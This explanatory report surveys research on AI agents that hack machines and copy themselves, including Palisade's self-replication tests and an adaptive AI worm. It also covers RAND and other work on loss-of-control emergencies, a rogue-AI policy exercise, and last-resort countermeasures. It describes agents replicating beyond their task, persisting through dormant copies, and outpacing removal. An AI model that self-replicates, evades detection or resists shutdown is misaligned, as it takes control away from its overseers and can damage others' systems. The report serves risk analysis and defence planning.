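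In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the security lab Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could copy themselves to other computers. An agent had to break into a remote computer, install the necessary software, copy its weights there and start a working replica, which then attacked the next computer. One agent, based on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, spread through four virtual machines on three continents, exploiting a different weakness each time. The success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Hosted models such as Claude can't access their own weights, so agents based on them installed Qwen instead.

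Palisade also simulated the agents' spread, assuming an unlimited supply of targets like those in the tests. In the simulation, one agent became 13,000 in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit. The test computers had weak defences and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack, whereas a real agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough chips.

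Copying a model also takes time and leaves traces. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes. Sending that takes about seven minutes at one gigabit per second and over an hour at 100 megabits per second. A company that watches for large unexplained transfers has a chance to notice the copying.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a separate experiment with an AI worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, in an isolated virtual network. The worm ran on a model small enough for a single graphics processor. Individual break-ins were unreliable, but failures did little to stop the worm because its copies kept returning to difficult targets until an attack worked.

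Defenders can stop such a worm without blocking every attack. Each copy produces an average of R new copies, where R is the number of machines it attacks before someone removes it, multiplied by the chance that an attack produces a new copy. With 20 attacks and a 10% chance of success, R is 2 and the number of copies doubles each generation. If better defences cut the chance to 4%, R falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 copies, including the first. But if each copy then survives twice as long and makes 40 attacks, R rises to 1.6 and the worm spreads again. Finding and removing copies quickly is therefore as important as repairing the weaknesses it exploits.

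An ordinary worm relies on a few known flaws, and fixing them can be enough to stop it. An AI worm can look for another way in, so each repair lowers q by less. This helps explain the warning quoted in Page's (2026) headline, *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, although her article also includes experts who see no cause for panic.

### Whether this has happened outside tests

There appears to be no confirmed case of an AI system keeping itself running and spreading outside a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did real damage to an outside company, but OpenAI was running them and could stop them. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that self-replicating AI would arrive soon (Bonifacic, 2026, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*). Bonifacic considers the threat less new than it seems, and self-copying programs have indeed troubled the internet since the Morris worm of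 1988.

The Palisade tests show that agents can copy themselves when someone tells them to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* tested whether agents would do so without being directly instructed. It put 21 agents in realistic working environments and found that the risk of self-replication was widespread but depended heavily on the situation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services the agent has deployed.

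An agent that makes copies in such a test may only be taking its assigned task too far, since keeping a service available can require more copies of it. Palisade says that current systems may not have a lasting motivation to replicate. For the next few years, harm seems more likely to come from a person who deliberately releases a self-spreading agent, which requires only open weights and a computer to start from, than from an agent that escapes on its own.

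### Deciding that an incident is an emergency

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published in July 2025 by the American research organisation RAND, examines how governments and companies should prepare for AI that people can no longer control. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreement on which abilities or warning signs matter most, and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Detection relied on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, which works poorly for open models. They also warned that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

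Somani and colleagues recommend shared criteria for detection, regular exercises at AI companies, mandatory reporting, protected channels for employees who raise concerns, and containment measures that work quickly. Most of these measures depend on a developer watching the system. The researchers also recommend tracking computing resources, which is more relevant to a modified copy on a stranger's server.

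Lawmakers have begun to recognise the problem. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, tried to supply the missing thresholds in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The paper lists seven indicators, including deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. Its scale runs from level 0, with no sign of these behaviours anywhere, to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work and the harm is on a large scale.

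The scale suits a government that wants to track the risk from year to year, but it would work less well as an alarm. Level 3 requires several incidents with a consistent pattern across different deployments, and a fast worm could do its damage while officials were still documenting those incidents. The indicators also concern what a system does against its operator's wishes, so a model stripped of its safeguards that follows a criminal's instructions may show none of them.

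Gruetzemacher sorts incidents by cause as well as severity. Accidental ones, such as trading agents that drive each other into a spiral, call for automatic circuit breakers like those that halt a stock market. For an AI that works against its controllers, he prefers a planned series of escalating steps that officials authorise, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and finally power supplies. An agent whose copies double every hour would leave little time for authorisation, so the mildest steps, such as isolating an infected data centre, probably need to be automatic for both kinds of incident.

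He also warns against lifting the measures too early. An agent could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again once the networks return. People who hold a stripped model can likewise wait until investigators lose interest.

### Why the response depended on attribution

RAND also tested how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of the "Robot Insurgency" exercise, which began in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. Of the 50 participants across all runs, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts.

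In the scenario's first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, officials learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

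- If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt further moves, for example around Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close technical cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first week about who was responsible could have ruled out the right response a week later. Participants therefore suggested measures that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing ways to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

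They also found that much of what they wanted didn't exist. They thought the government had little ability to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything, and that it would need help from the manufacturers, some of which were abroad. They asked for faster analysis of AI models, backup systems, communications that an intruder couldn't compromise, and a private channel to China agreed in advance.

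RAND wrote the scenario, so the exercise shows how experienced people reason when they lack information, not how likely such an attack is or whether these measures would work. The problem they faced also arises in smaller incidents. A company attacked by an unknown agent has to decide whether to call the police, a foreign government's cyber agency or an AI developer that may not realise its own agents are responsible.

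### Three last resorts

In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November 2025), Vermeer examined three options that the United States might be able to use quickly and alone if an AI had spread around the world and threatened human survival. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thinks would be better whenever officials can identify specific targets.

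An electromagnetic pulse comes from a nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground. The pulse creates sudden voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At its maximum strength of 50,000 volts per metre, it produces about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin small components. But buildings weaken the pulse. A building with metal siding and no windows cuts it to a tenth of its strength, so data centres may be among the better protected targets.

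A single detonation reaches a very large area but gives more than 75% of the maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take some 50 to 100 detonations. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land, about 15 million square kilometres, would take 150 weapons (15,000,000 ÷ 100,000), with pauses between detonations while the atmosphere recovers.

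Using a nuclear electromagnetic pulse to disable a harmful AI might do more harm than good. The pulse could cripple the power and communications that people need to survive and to fight the AI, while the AI recovered from backups or shielded machines. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option is probably not viable.

A **global internet shutdown** would aim to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

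- The largest network operators could withdraw the routing information that tells other networks how to reach them. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and nearly all of them would have to act together.
- The operators of the root servers, which help turn website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine of the 12 are based in the United States, so this is easier to arrange. Stored copies would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
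- Governments could physically disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some key cables might disrupt most traffic, but private networks and satellites would carry some of the rest.

Any of these would also disrupt banks, emergency services, industry and the armed forces. A shutdown contains the AI but does not remove it, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

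Specialised counter-AI would do less damage to infrastructure. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that spread widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI that finds and deletes its copies. Defenders could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its resources. But tight human control might make the hunter too slow to win, and giving it enough freedom to win might turn it into a second rogue AI. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they remain highly speculative.

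He doesn't expect any of the three to be reliable, even together. He advises preventing such a crisis and agreeing beforehand on coordinated local measures. None of the options makes sense against people misusing a stripped model, since the harm from shutting down the internet would far exceed the harm from most crimes.

### Defences that work without recalling anything

Making targets harder to attack is usually cheaper. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy, and Gruetzemacher calls it politically easier than slowing AI development. Resilience's main advantage against modified models is that it also works against copies nobody knows about.

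Software updates are the clearest example of a defense that still works once a harmful model is in circulation. After a hospital has repaired a flaw in its software, an attacker can't use that flaw, whichever model found it. But first someone has to find the flaw, the software maker has to fix it, and users have to install the fix. The last step can take longest. Microsoft published a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited in March 2017, and 59 days later the worm still infected more than 200,000 computers.

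Screening DNA orders targets a different bottleneck, which is access to genetic material. Someone who uses a model to help design a dangerous virus still needs that material, and many people would have to order it. A supplier can check the requested sequence against those of known dangerous organisms and verify who the customer is. These checks work whether the customer got help from a model with its safeguards removed or from a textbook. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so a country with 95% coverage may be much less than 95% protected.

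Banks and companies can stop many frauds without detecting AI. A company can require staff to confirm any change of payment details by calling a number they already have, which works however well the fraudulent letter is written. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a payment for up to an extra 72 hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Such checks delay some honest payments, and they fail if staff skip them when a request seems urgent.

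Early access to new models helps defenders most with software, where they can use the models to look for flaws and suggest repairs. In biology, a model might help researchers improve screening, but they would still have to build and test the defences in the physical world.

### What a four-month head start is enough for

The case for early access assumes that defenders can prepare before open-weight models catch up. With a lag of four months, or about 120 days, they could prepare only some defences in time. The times in the table are rough, except the vaccine's.

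| Defence | Realistic time | Position after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back to confirm payments | Days to weeks | In place |
| Repairing software that updates itself | Weeks to months | Mostly done |
| Repairing hospital or factory equipment | Months to years | Largely exposed |
| Screening at a DNA supplier that is willing | Weeks to months | Probably in place |
| Requiring every DNA supplier to screen | Years | Barely begun |
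| A vaccine against a new virus | 11 months for Covid-19 | A little over a third of the way |

Suppose defenders take 30 days to find a flaw and the software maker takes another 30 to fix it. That leaves 60 days for a million affected computers to install the update before the open model arrives. If half of the remaining computers update every five days, as automatic updates might achieve, only about 240 will still be exposed by then. If it takes 30 days for half to update, 250,000 will still be exposed. Whether the head start is long enough therefore depends heavily on how quickly computers are updated, which has little to do with AI.

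Slow users are also at risk before day 120, because attackers can turn the published fix into an attack, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

Defenders may also get less than the full lag. If the lag is 120 days and a hospital's security firm spends six weeks proving its identity to the provider, the firm has about two and a half months left. A provider can make up for this by giving approved defenders the model before its commercial release. Two months of early access would give them 180 days instead of 120.

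Biosecurity needs a longer schedule. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first vaccine in early December, which was exceptionally fast. Manufacturing doses and vaccinating people took much longer. The United States first published guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, and the guidance was still voluntary when it was revised in 2023. A supplier can adopt screening within the four-month lag, but no government is likely to write a law, agree it with other countries and enforce it everywhere in that time.

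Open models also keep gaining new abilities, so defenders face a new deadline with each generation. Automatic updates and universal DNA screening would help every time, which makes them better investments than an emergency programme for one model. Work on biological defences has to start before a hosted model shows the dangerous ability. Otherwise, four months is too short, and developers would have to withhold the weights of any model with that ability for years.
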